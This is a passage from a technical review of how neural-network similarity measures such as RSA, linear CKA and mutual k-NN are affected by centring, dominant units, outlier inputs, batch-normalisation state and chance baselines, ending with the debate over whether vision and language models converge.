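The means and standard deviations also depend on which inputs the analyst uses to estimate them. If the only two inputs produce the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cosine similarity between those patterns after centring is −1. Adding a third input with the pattern (0, 0, 1) raises it to −0.5, although neither of the original patterns has changed. A score for a subset of inputs can therefore depend on whether the analyst centred before or after selecting the subset.

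This happens in real data when the estimation set is broader than the comparison set. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) standardised each voxel in brain scans over all 9,840 trials of an experiment, but his comparison used 720 images that all came from one session per person. The voxels' means over that session were not zero, so a shared pattern remained even though the data were normalised in the usual sense.

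### What an offset does

The correlation between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) across their three units is −0.5. Adding 10 to the first unit of both gives (11, 0, 0) and (10, 1, 0), whose correlation is about 0.996. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is $\sqrt2$ both before and after the change.

An offset would do little harm to RSA if it raised all correlations without changing their order, since RSA usually compares ranks. To see why the order can change, subtract each pattern's own mean and let $u$ be the direction of the remaining offset, with length 1. Each pattern is then $a_i u + e_i$, where $e_i$ is at right angles to $u$. If the offset is large, the angles between patterns are small, and the correlation distance is approximately

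$$1 - r_{ij} \approx \frac12\left\|\frac{e_i}{a_i} - \frac{e_j}{a_j}\right\|^2$$

In a layer with many units, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are often nearly at right angles to each other. The distance is then close to

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\|e_i\|^2}{a_i^2} + \frac{\|e_j\|^2}{a_j^2}\right)$$

This is a sum of one term for each input, with no term for what the two inputs have in common. An input that departs strongly from the shared pattern is therefore far from all the others, regardless of its content. Two networks can then have similar RDMs because the same inputs depart most from each network's own shared pattern. Text length has this effect under mean pooling. In Leutenegger's data, the effect was strong enough that centring reversed a ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain.

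Centring also accounts for much of the difference between RSA and CKA. If $D$ contains squared Euclidean distances and $H$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean over inputs, then

$$-\tfrac12 HDH = HXX^\top H$$

The right-hand side is the table that linear CKA compares. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) accordingly treats RSA with an extra centring step as equivalent to CKA. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) uses "whitening" for a correction to the entries of an RDM, which leaves the units unchanged. The correction accounts for correlated errors in the entries, which arise because each input appears in many pairs. With ordinary distance estimates and independent noise of equal size, the corrected similarity is also identical to linear CKA.

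### Length and angle

The distance between two activation vectors depends on their lengths and on the angle $\theta$ between them. Expanding the square gives

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\|x\|\|y\|\cos\theta$$

Adding and subtracting $2\|x\|\|y\|$ separates the two parts:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \underbrace{(\|x\|-\|y\|)^2}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{2\|x\|\|y\|(1-\cos\theta)}_{\text{angle}}$$

The angle part also scales with the vectors' lengths, so the same angle counts for more between long vectors than between short ones.

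Lengths and angles are measured from zero, so adding the same offset to two patterns changes how much of the distance between them is due to length and how much to angle, but not the distance itself. The table shows this for the two patterns from the example.

| Version | Cosine | Length part | Angle part | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 added to the first unit | 0.995 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2 |
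| Centred over the two inputs | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

RSA with cosine distance and mutual k-NN with cosine similarity depend only on the angles between activation vectors. Correlation distance depends on the angles after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. Euclidean distance and Procrustes distance depend on both the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. Linear CKA does too, because each entry of its similarity matrix is $\|x_i\|\|x_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}$, with lengths and angles measured from the mean activation vector across inputs.

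Differences in length and angle between activation vectors can be almost unrelated. For each pair of images, Leutenegger calculated the difference in length and one minus the cosine, both after centring. Across the pairs he used, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.09 in his convolutional networks and at most 0.01 in the brain scans of three people. Cosine and Euclidean distance may therefore measure quite different properties of the same activations. Scaling each input's activation vector to length 1 before computing CKA removes the length differences, although the centring inside CKA introduces new ones.

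### How a few units can decide a score

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The large unit accounts for about half of the total variance, 100 out of 199. Its influence on linear CKA is much greater, because CKA weights the overlap between two directions by the product of their variances. If we compare the layer with itself, the large unit contributes $100^2 = 10{,}000$ to the numerator and the other 99 together contribute 99.

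If another network has the same large unit but 99 unrelated small ones, CKA is therefore about 0.99, apart from chance agreement. CKA drops to about 0.01 if the network instead has the same 99 small units and an unrelated large one, so in both cases it is a poor guide to how many of the 100 units match.

Yamins and Nayebi prove this point more generally. Scaling or duplicating units changes their weight in linear CKA, so even a perfect linear match between two networks does not determine the score. For example, two networks may contain the same two independent features, with variances of 100 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 100 in the second. Their linear CKA is 0.02, although a linear map converts either network's activations into the other's.

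The directions with the most variance may be irrelevant to the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong random noise spread over many units. If the shared part has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, the paper derives that linear CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

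### Rogue dimensions in language models

Researchers noticed the problem in language models when they found very high cosine similarities between random words. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into one term per unit, $u_i v_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 units per layer. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.981, and a single unit contributed 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three units contributed 97% of the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel called such units rogue dimensions.

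A unit with a large but constant value raises every cosine without affecting which tokens are most similar, so the team also tested what makes the cosines vary. They removed the largest unit and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones for the last layer of XLNet and 4.6% for the next-to-last layer of BERT. They explained 99.8% for Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector.

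The team then set individual units to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the units that dominated the cosine had very little effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Many rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first token of the text.

They compared three remedies:

- standardising every unit
- "all-but-the-top", which subtracts the mean vector and removes the largest principal components, here seven
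- replacing each activation with its rank within the vector

Each correction was judged by how well the resulting similarities between words matched human ratings. Standardising worked best, improving the match everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. All-but-the-top still left a poor match in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Using ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardising or all-but-the-top. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance.

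These results concern similarities between words within one model, and the team could use human ratings to choose a remedy. There is usually no such outside standard for how similar two networks are.

### Massive activations and CKA

This problem is more severe in current language models. Massive activations are extremely large values that occur in a few units, typically at a few tokens. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied them while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the internal activations of the larger Qwen3-4B. Before this training, the middle layers of the two models already had a linear CKA of 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on a set of mathematics problems and the large one scored 82.9%.

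In all five models examined, the largest average absolute activation of any unit was 32 to 83 times that of the median unit. Removing the top 1% of units from each model (20 of 2,048 in the small model) changed the map of CKA scores between layers. Before, the middle layers all scored about 0.98 with one another, so the scores did little to show which layers correspond. Afterwards, the best matches were closer to equal relative depth, but some layers of the large model still never appeared as a best match, and the last layers scored only 0.38.

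They examined other researchers' training method, which maps both models' activations into a small shared space and measures the cosine there. That cosine was 0.88 with all units and 0.29 without the massive ones.

Massive activations affect CKA because they are concentrated at a few tokens, which gives their units a high variance. If a unit were equally large for every token, centring would remove its effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once a token develops massive activations in one layer, its activations stay very similar in later layers, even for different texts. If the sample contains these tokens, they are likely to stand out in the same rows of the matrix at every layer, which would explain why so many pairs of layers score near 1.

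The massive units can matter for training even though they make CKA hard to interpret. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the quantity that this method optimises, the small model's final score on the mathematics problems fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. But in their own method, which uses internal activations only for the first ten steps, leaving the massive units out made almost no difference (59.7% against 59.4%).

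### The block pattern in layer maps

A few inputs can dominate a score, just as a few units can. The sum of squares in CKA's denominator includes the fourth power of each input's distance from the mean, so an input ten times further from the mean than the others contributes as much through this term as 10,000 ordinary inputs.

The best-known case began with a 2020 study of wide and deep convolutional networks by Nguyen and colleagues. They found that maps of the CKA between all pairs of layers in a network often contain a large bright square, which they called the block structure. The square means that many consecutive layers have nearly identical representations. It appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, and even small networks showed it when trained on fewer images.

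In the layers of the block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance. When each of two layers is dominated by its first component, the linear CKA between them is close to the squared cosine between those two components and depends very little on the other components. Removing the first component from the activations made the block nearly disappear.

Two years later, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) explained this in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* by looking at where each picture falls on the first component. A few pictures had values orders of magnitude above the median. These pictures looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that had the same design but different starting weights. A plain blue image produced even larger activations in the first network, while a plain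 white one did not.

The team then left out the 10% of test images with the largest values, and the block disappeared in all three networks they tested. In one network, leaving out 1% was enough. The block had therefore shown that the layers agreed about a small group of images with a certain background.

Scaling each input to length 1 does not fully solve this problem. The dominant pictures have long activation vectors that also point in similar directions, so the group still differs from the other pictures in angle. Linear CKA gave the strongest blocks, but versions based on cosine similarity or a Gaussian kernel were also sensitive to the group. Leaving out the dominant pictures removed the block under every version.

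The pattern also affects comparisons between networks. Two networks with blocks may score low because one reacts strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones, even if they respond similarly to most pictures. In the 2020 study, layers outside the block were often similar across networks of different widths and depths, while those inside it were specific to each network.

The block is still a real property of these networks. Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of its layers with little loss of accuracy, which fits the idea that those layers change the representation very little. But the CKA value does not describe how the layers treat a typical image. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises work by Davari and colleagues showing that moving the activations for a group of inputs can also change CKA without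 changing what the network does.

### The state of batch normalisation

Batch normalisation uses the means and variances of the current batch in training mode, but running averages stored during training in evaluation mode. In an untrained network, these averages still have their default values, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so batch normalisation in evaluation mode leaves the activations almost unchanged.

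Researchers often compare a trained network with an untrained one to find out what learning contributes. If the untrained network has default normalisation statistics, it is not a matched control, because the two networks differ in whether their activations are normalised as well as in their weights. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) found that the stored default variance in a small convolutional network was off by a factor of 7 in the first block of layers, 37 in the second and 202 in the third.

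A better control keeps the random weights and estimates the normalisation statistics from data. Leutenegger ran 50 batches of images through the untrained network in training mode without updating its weights. He then compared the first block with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, using images 224 pixels wide and the same weights each time. With default statistics, the RSA score was 0.053. Calibrating on images of the same width lowered it by 0.003 or 0.009, depending on the image collection, and calibrating on images 32 pixels wide lowered it by 0.019 or 0.014.

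Calibrating on the 720 test images themselves made the stored statistics almost exactly right, yet it gave the lowest score of all the versions tested. An analyst therefore can't choose a calibration set by its score and needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result, such as the trained network having learned from those images.

The sensitivity also depends on the measure. In one person's scans, the calibrated and uncalibrated networks' scores differed by 0.047 under RSA with raw units and correlation distance. Standardising the units reduced the difference to 0.002. This suggests that calibration acted mainly through the units' means and scales, which correlation distance does not correct.

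Batch normalisation can also be left in the wrong mode. In Leutenegger's earlier work, a programming error left two of five kinds of network in training mode while he recorded their activations, so the representation of each image depended on the other images in its batch. One of these networks, trained with a rule based on the timing of simulated nerve impulses, had seemed unusual because its similarity to V1 stayed the same at every image size. After he fixed the error, its similarity fell as the images grew, like that of every other trained network.

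Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used training mode to follow networks during training, when the stored averages might not yet suit the test images. Layer normalisation has no stored averages, so untrained transformers don't have this problem.

### The case against standardising every unit

Standardising removes offsets and stops single units from dominating. Its main drawback is that it gives every unit the same variance, including units that barely respond. Suppose that two networks share 10 identical units with a standard deviation of 1, and that each also has 90 nearly silent units whose activations are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise makes up 0.09% of the variance before standardising and 90% afterwards. Ignoring chance agreement, linear CKA falls from almost 1 to 0.1.

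A unit whose activation never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so it can't be standardised. Leutenegger set units to zero if their standard deviation was below $10^{-8}$. This rule catches constant units but misses units with small standard deviations above that threshold.

The other objection is that variance may be part of what a network has learned. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also learns faster along high-variance directions, at least in linear networks. Methods that transfer the style of one picture to another rely on Euclidean distances between activations, which depend mostly on the large components. They would not work as well as they do if these distances were meaningless.

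The effect of standardising also depends on how the dominant variance is spread over the units. If two independent units have standard deviations of 10 and 1, standardising gives them equal variance. If the same representation is rotated by 45 degrees, both units have a standard deviation of about 7.1 and their correlation is 0.98. Standardising then divides both by the same number, so one direction still has 100 times the variance of the other. Standardising therefore works well on rogue dimensions, which are single units, but it may do little about a dominant component spread over a whole layer, as in the block pattern.

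Centring is less of a problem, since it leaves all distances between inputs unchanged. But it removes the average response pattern, and Leutenegger notes that some neuroscientists argue a brain area's average pattern carries information and should be kept in comparisons.

Whether to standardise depends on whether the network uses the differences in scale between units, which an analyst can partly test. One way is to set the largest units to a fixed value and see whether the output changes, as Timkey and van Schijndel did. Another is to use the network's own scaling by reading activations after the next normalisation step, if there is one, because its learned gain determines how strongly each unit affects later layers. This fits the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, in which linear CKA did much better just after the gain than just before it. Reading after the gain can therefore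 correct the scale of the units without treating them all as equally important.

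## Similarity that arises by chance from wide layers, few inputs and many layer pairs

Two unrelated representations should get a similarity score of zero. Many measures give them a higher score, called the chance baseline, which can depend on the number of units and inputs. Models differ in width and depth, so the baseline can differ between them and change their ranking.

### The baseline of linear CKA

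Suppose two layers have $d$ units each, and every activation is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For $n$ inputs, linear CKA compares two $n \times n$ matrices, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is a sum of $d$ squares and so is close to $d$. Each of the other $n(n-1)$ entries in a matrix is a sum of $d$ products of independent numbers, with mean 0 and mean square $d$.

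The numerator of CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. Off the diagonal, positive and negative products roughly cancel. On the diagonal, all $n$ products are close to $d^2$. The denominator contains both kinds of entry, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n(n-1)d} \approx \frac{d}{d+n}$$

In a wide layer, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Both layers' tables of inner products between inputs are then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which is enough to make CKA high. For layers of widths $p$ and $q$ compared on $n$ inputs, the baseline CKA is the geometric mean of $p/(p+n)$ and $q/(q+n)$.

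Many convolutional networks end with a feature map of 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels. Global average pooling leaves 2,048 units, and flattening leaves 100,352. The table gives the baselines for independent activations.

| Comparison | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, both maps averaged | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Linear CKA, one averaged and one flattened | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
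| Linear CKA, both maps flattened | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Mutual k-NN, ten neighbours | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

With 1,024 inputs, a CKA of 0.9 could be below the level expected by chance if the feature maps are flattened, but would be far above it if they are averaged.

The baseline does not simply add to the score. Suppose the units of one layer are noisy copies of the units of the other, and the CKA would be $t$ with unlimited inputs. Repeating the calculation with this shared signal gives

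$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx c + (1-c)\,t, \qquad c = \frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 1,024 inputs and $t = 0.25$, two layers of 768 units would score 0.57 and two layers of 8,192 units would score 0.92. Gröger and colleagues proved that the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the value of $t$. They also compared vision transformers of different widths from the same family on 1,024 images. The score that a pair of layers had to exceed to beat chance had a correlation of 0.88 with their combined width.

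### Effective width

Real units are correlated and differ in variance, which lowers the baseline. The relevant quantity is the participation ratio, which is computed from the variances $\lambda_i$ of a representation's principal directions:

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective width $\gamma$ equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For normally distributed activations and $n$ inputs, the baseline becomes $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$, so the CKA values in the table are upper limits. Neighbouring positions in a feature map usually respond similarly, so the effective width of a flattened map is probably far below 100,352. If it were 500, the baseline with 1,024 inputs would be 0.33.

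Scaling the units also changes the effective width. The layer described earlier, with one unit of standard deviation 10 and 99 units of standard deviation 1, has a participation ratio of about 4. Standardising raises it to 100. With 1,024 inputs, this raises the baseline from 0.004 to 0.09, so standardising only one model's units also changes the similarity expected by chance.

An analyst can calculate the baseline for real activations without assuming any distribution. Let $K$ and $L$ be the centred tables of inner products for the two systems. Averaged over every possible shuffle of one system's inputs, linear CKA is exactly

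$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}K\,\operatorname{tr}L}{(n-1)\,\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_X\hat\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the participation ratio measured on the inputs used. This follows because averaging $L$ over all shuffles makes all its diagonal entries equal and all its other entries equal. The measured ratio can't exceed $n-1$, and the baseline is 1 when both systems reach that limit.

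### Baselines of other measures

Mutual k-NN has a much lower baseline. If two representations are unrelated, an input's $k$ neighbours in one are a random draw from the $n-1$ other inputs, as far as the second representation is concerned. Each of them is among the $k$ neighbours in the second with probability $k/(n-1)$, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_k] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 0.0098. The formula doesn't include layer width, which is set by each model's architecture, and the analyst can use the same $k$ for every model.

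RSA's baseline also stays near zero in the simulations by Gröger and colleagues. RSA leaves out the diagonal of each table, so it avoids the main source of the problem. Procrustes similarity rises with width much as CKA does, but the baseline of mean CCA peaks when the number of units is close to the number of inputs.

### Removing the baseline from CKA

Since the diagonal causes most of the bias, debiased CKA leaves it out. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the uncentred tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero. The ordinary numerator is replaced by

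$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

and the same formula, with $\mathring K$ or $\mathring L$ used twice, gives the two parts of the denominator. The last two terms do the work of centring, because ordinary centring would mix the diagonal back into the other entries. The formula comes from work by Song and colleagues, and Kornblith and colleagues added it to CKA in a later version of their paper. Debiased CKA can be slightly negative for unrelated representations. It also needs at least four inputs, so it could not have been used on the text pairs with only three shared tokens in the study of code and translations.

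Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the correction on pairs of random matrices. One matrix had 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed at zero over this range, whereas ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula above.

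They then compared the layers of two convolutional networks with recordings from human visual areas. The functional MRI data covered 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, but it rose in the same way after the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. The rise was therefore not evidence about which layers resemble the brain. For MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the real MRI data and zero for the real MEG data and all shuffled data.

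The correction assumes that the inputs are independent draws from some larger set, such as all natural images. It also treats the recorded units as the whole system. This is correct for a network layer that the analyst reads in full, but not for a brain area in which electrodes pick up a small fraction of the cells. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. If $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded units and $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ the participation ratios of the full populations, the expected score is approximately the true one multiplied by

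$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}$$

If 200 units are recorded from each of two perfectly aligned populations with a participation ratio of 300, the expected score is 0.40 instead of 1. The error arises in the denominator, which compares each system with itself, so the same units appear on both sides. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that also removes the terms that pair a unit with itself. In their simulation, it recovered the true value of 1 even with few units.

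This second correction assumes that the recorded units are a random sample from a much larger population and that the two systems' samples are independent. Some bias remains because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, but this bias was small in the reported tests.

When Gröger and colleagues simulated two representations with a shared signal plus noise, the estimator of Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. This is probably because it estimates the score for an unlimited number of units, where noise that is independent in each unit would average out. That makes sense when only some of the units were recorded, but in a complete network layer the noise is part of the representation.

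### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Debiasing makes the average score for unrelated layers zero, but individual scores still vary around zero. An analyst who computes many scores and reports the highest will usually report a positive number.

Let $\mu$ be the chance baseline and let $\sigma$ describe how far scores vary above it. Gröger and colleagues assume that the probability of a single score exceeding $\mu + t$ is at most $\exp(-t^2/2\sigma^2)$. The probability that at least one of $M$ scores does so is then at most $M$ times as large. This limit only falls below 1 when $t$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, which leads to the bound

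$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $C = 3$ is large enough. The bound doesn't require the scores to be independent.

The highest score expected by chance rises slowly with the number of layer pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while the models with 24 and 36 layers in the earlier example have 864. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the baseline for 144 pairs and 3.2 for 864. In real networks, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the 864 pairs amount to fewer independent comparisons and the inflation is smaller.

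Searching layer pairs for the highest score also makes the width problem worse. The baseline of ordinary CKA depends on the layers' effective width, so it varies between layers even if they all have the same number of units. The search therefore favours pairs of layers whose variance is spread over many directions. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so their scores are raised both by the larger number of layer pairs and by the higher baseline.

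### Calibration by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by finding out what the whole procedure would report for unrelated representations:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the summary to be reported, here the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model at random, and apply the same shuffle to every layer of that model. Leave the other model as it is.
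3. Recompute all the scores and take their maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Put the original maximum and the shuffled ones in order, and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of them do not exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale the original maximum.

The rescaled score is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

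The rescaling keeps a perfect match at 1 and sets any score up to the threshold $\tau$ to 0. It needs the division by $1-\tau$ as well as the subtraction of $\tau$ because a high baseline also compresses the range above it, as in the example of the layers with 768 and 8,192 units. The p-value is the share of the 201 values, including the original maximum, that are at least as high as that maximum.

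Shuffling breaks the link between the two models but leaves each model's activations unchanged, including their widths, correlations and extreme values. Using one shuffle for all layers also preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Shuffling each layer separately would make the scores less correlated, so their maximum would tend to be higher and the correction would be too strict.

Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates similarity by chance. By construction, about 5% of unrelated pairs exceed their own threshold, which is 43 of 864 pairs on average, and the analyst would report the highest of them. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with simulated models of 2 to 128 layers whose activations were independent noise. The maximum of separately corrected scores rose with the number of layers, but not when they corrected the maximum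 itself. Debiased CKA has the same limitation because it also corrects one pair at a time.

The method works for any measure, and it is fairly fast for linear CKA because shuffling the inputs only reorders an already computed table. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers, or about 17 seconds for 864 pairs.

Calibration corrects the value of the maximum score but not the choice of layers. Under ordinary CKA, a layer pair may have the highest raw score because its baseline is high, even though another pair is more strongly related. Debiasing the scores before calibrating their maximum avoids most of this problem.

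The p-value from shuffling the inputs is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing would be as likely as the real one if the models had no relationship. For example, 1,000 frames from 50 videos contain much less independent information than 1,000 unrelated pictures, because frames from the same video look alike. An ordinary shuffle therefore makes chance similarity look rarer than it is. One remedy is to shuffle whole videos, keeping each video's frames together. Another is to shuffle frames within each video, but this tests whether the models represent differences within videos similarly.

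Calibration fixes the meaning of only 0 and 1. Nobody knows how much similarity a calibrated 0.2 represents, and a 0.2 under CKA is not comparable with one under mutual k-NN.

A score above the shuffled baseline is also weak evidence of learned similarity, because shuffling the inputs removes any relationship between two representations, including one that exists without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Effective width could explain some of the higher score, but untrained networks that receive the same texts can also be truly similar. In the simulation by Chun and colleagues, for example, every unit is a random weighted sum of the same inputs. Two large populations of such units preserve nearly the same inner products between inputs, so their true CKA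 is 1. Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA stays at zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but this example shows that it can't do so in general. Measuring what training contributes therefore requires comparisons with untrained networks as well as shuffled inputs.

### Do vision and language models converge as they grow?

The best-known use of the method is a re-analysis of the claim by Huh and colleagues that more capable language models align better with vision models. They relied on mutual k-NN after finding only a very weak trend under CKA. Their highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. Correcting for chance does not resolve the question, because subtracting a baseline of 0.01 and rescaling still leaves about 0.15. Later studies also reported convergence under CKA and similar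 measures.

Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, the same pooling and the same search over layers. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between its scores and the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
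| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The raw correlation of 0.86 for linear CKA is compatible with the "very weak trend" reported by Huh and colleagues, since scores can rise consistently by small amounts. Debiasing alone lowers the correlation only to 0.65, so correcting for width but not for the search over layer pairs would have left much of the trend in place.

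Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence largely disappears in measures that use all pairs of inputs. This is clearly right for debiased CKA. The 0.45 that remains for linear CKA may reflect a weak real trend or come from the choice of layers under ordinary CKA. The 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models, so they provide much less evidence about capability than 204 independent pairs would.

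The similarity of all 204 pairs remained significantly above chance under both CKA and mutual k-NN. Whether the trend survived depended on the measure. It survived almost unchanged in mutual k-NN, on which the original claim mainly rested. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical reply, takes their result to mean that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. That is a fair reading of the trend in CKA but not of the one in mutual k-NN.

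Part of the narrower claim is that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. The evidence comes from CKA with a Gaussian kernel so narrow that only very close inputs count as similar. Calibration reduced its scores from near 1 to about zero. But when two inputs are ten kernel widths apart, their similarity is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. At that spacing, both models' similarity tables are almost exactly the identity matrix, whatever the models have learned, so the test had little chance of finding agreement.

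### Neighbours, distances and the size of the neighbourhood

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of distances. They argue that CKA and mutual k-NN differ in two ways. CKA covers all inputs and depends on how similar they are, while mutual k-NN covers only neighbours and ignores exact distances. Either difference could explain why only one of the trends survives.

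To separate the two, they introduced a measure that covers all inputs but ignores distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. With the same calibration and the same 204 pairs of models, the tree score generally rose with capability, much as mutual k-NN had. Across the pairs, the two calibrated scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

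They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the tree is a doubtful measure of global structure. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links connect nearest neighbours. The tree score's very high correlation with mutual k-NN may mean that the two scores largely measure the same thing.

Their result on distances is stronger. They gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. In a mild version, a 5% disagreement reduced the weight by about 5%, and the two scores kept 86% and 83% of their value. In a strict version, the same disagreement reduced the weight by over 99%, and the scores kept less than 6%. Some drop follows from the definition, but the scores also rose less steeply with capability as the rule became stricter. This supports the view that the models converge on relations between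 inputs more than on distances.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues question whether an input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are local at all. These neighbours are the nearest 1%, and with so few inputs to choose from, they may have little in common with the input. When the team searched among 15 million inputs instead, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the inputs as the data grew.

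Chance can't explain this drop, because correcting for it changes the scores by at most 0.009. The lower score is about 12,000 times its chance baseline, compared with about 14 times for the higher score. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so models with an overlap of about 1% share only coarse structure. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on equally large sets, so a low score is not inevitable with so many inputs.

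They therefore think both results of Gröger and colleagues reflect the same coarse overlap. This overlap explains why the models share neighbours at the 1% level, but not why the trend with capability persists under one measure and disappears under the other. It is also consistent with every pair staying above chance under CKA. On ImageNet pictures with detailed captions, calibrated CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the level between vision models, while RSA reached only 51 to 58%.

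The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 55 language models, including recent ones, and tested whether a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' scores. For tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted those scores less accurately than their average did. For two measures closer to plain text prediction, the line still had some predictive value under mutual k-NN, but not under calibrated CKA or RSA.

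## A case in detail: do untrained networks match visual cortex better than trained ones?

An untrained network has random weights, so any resemblance to the brain must come from its architecture and the images. Several studies have found that training adds little to the match, or even makes it worse. Leutenegger found a result like this and then varied the settings behind it, so his work is an unusually complete record of how a conclusion can change with those settings.

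### Earlier reports

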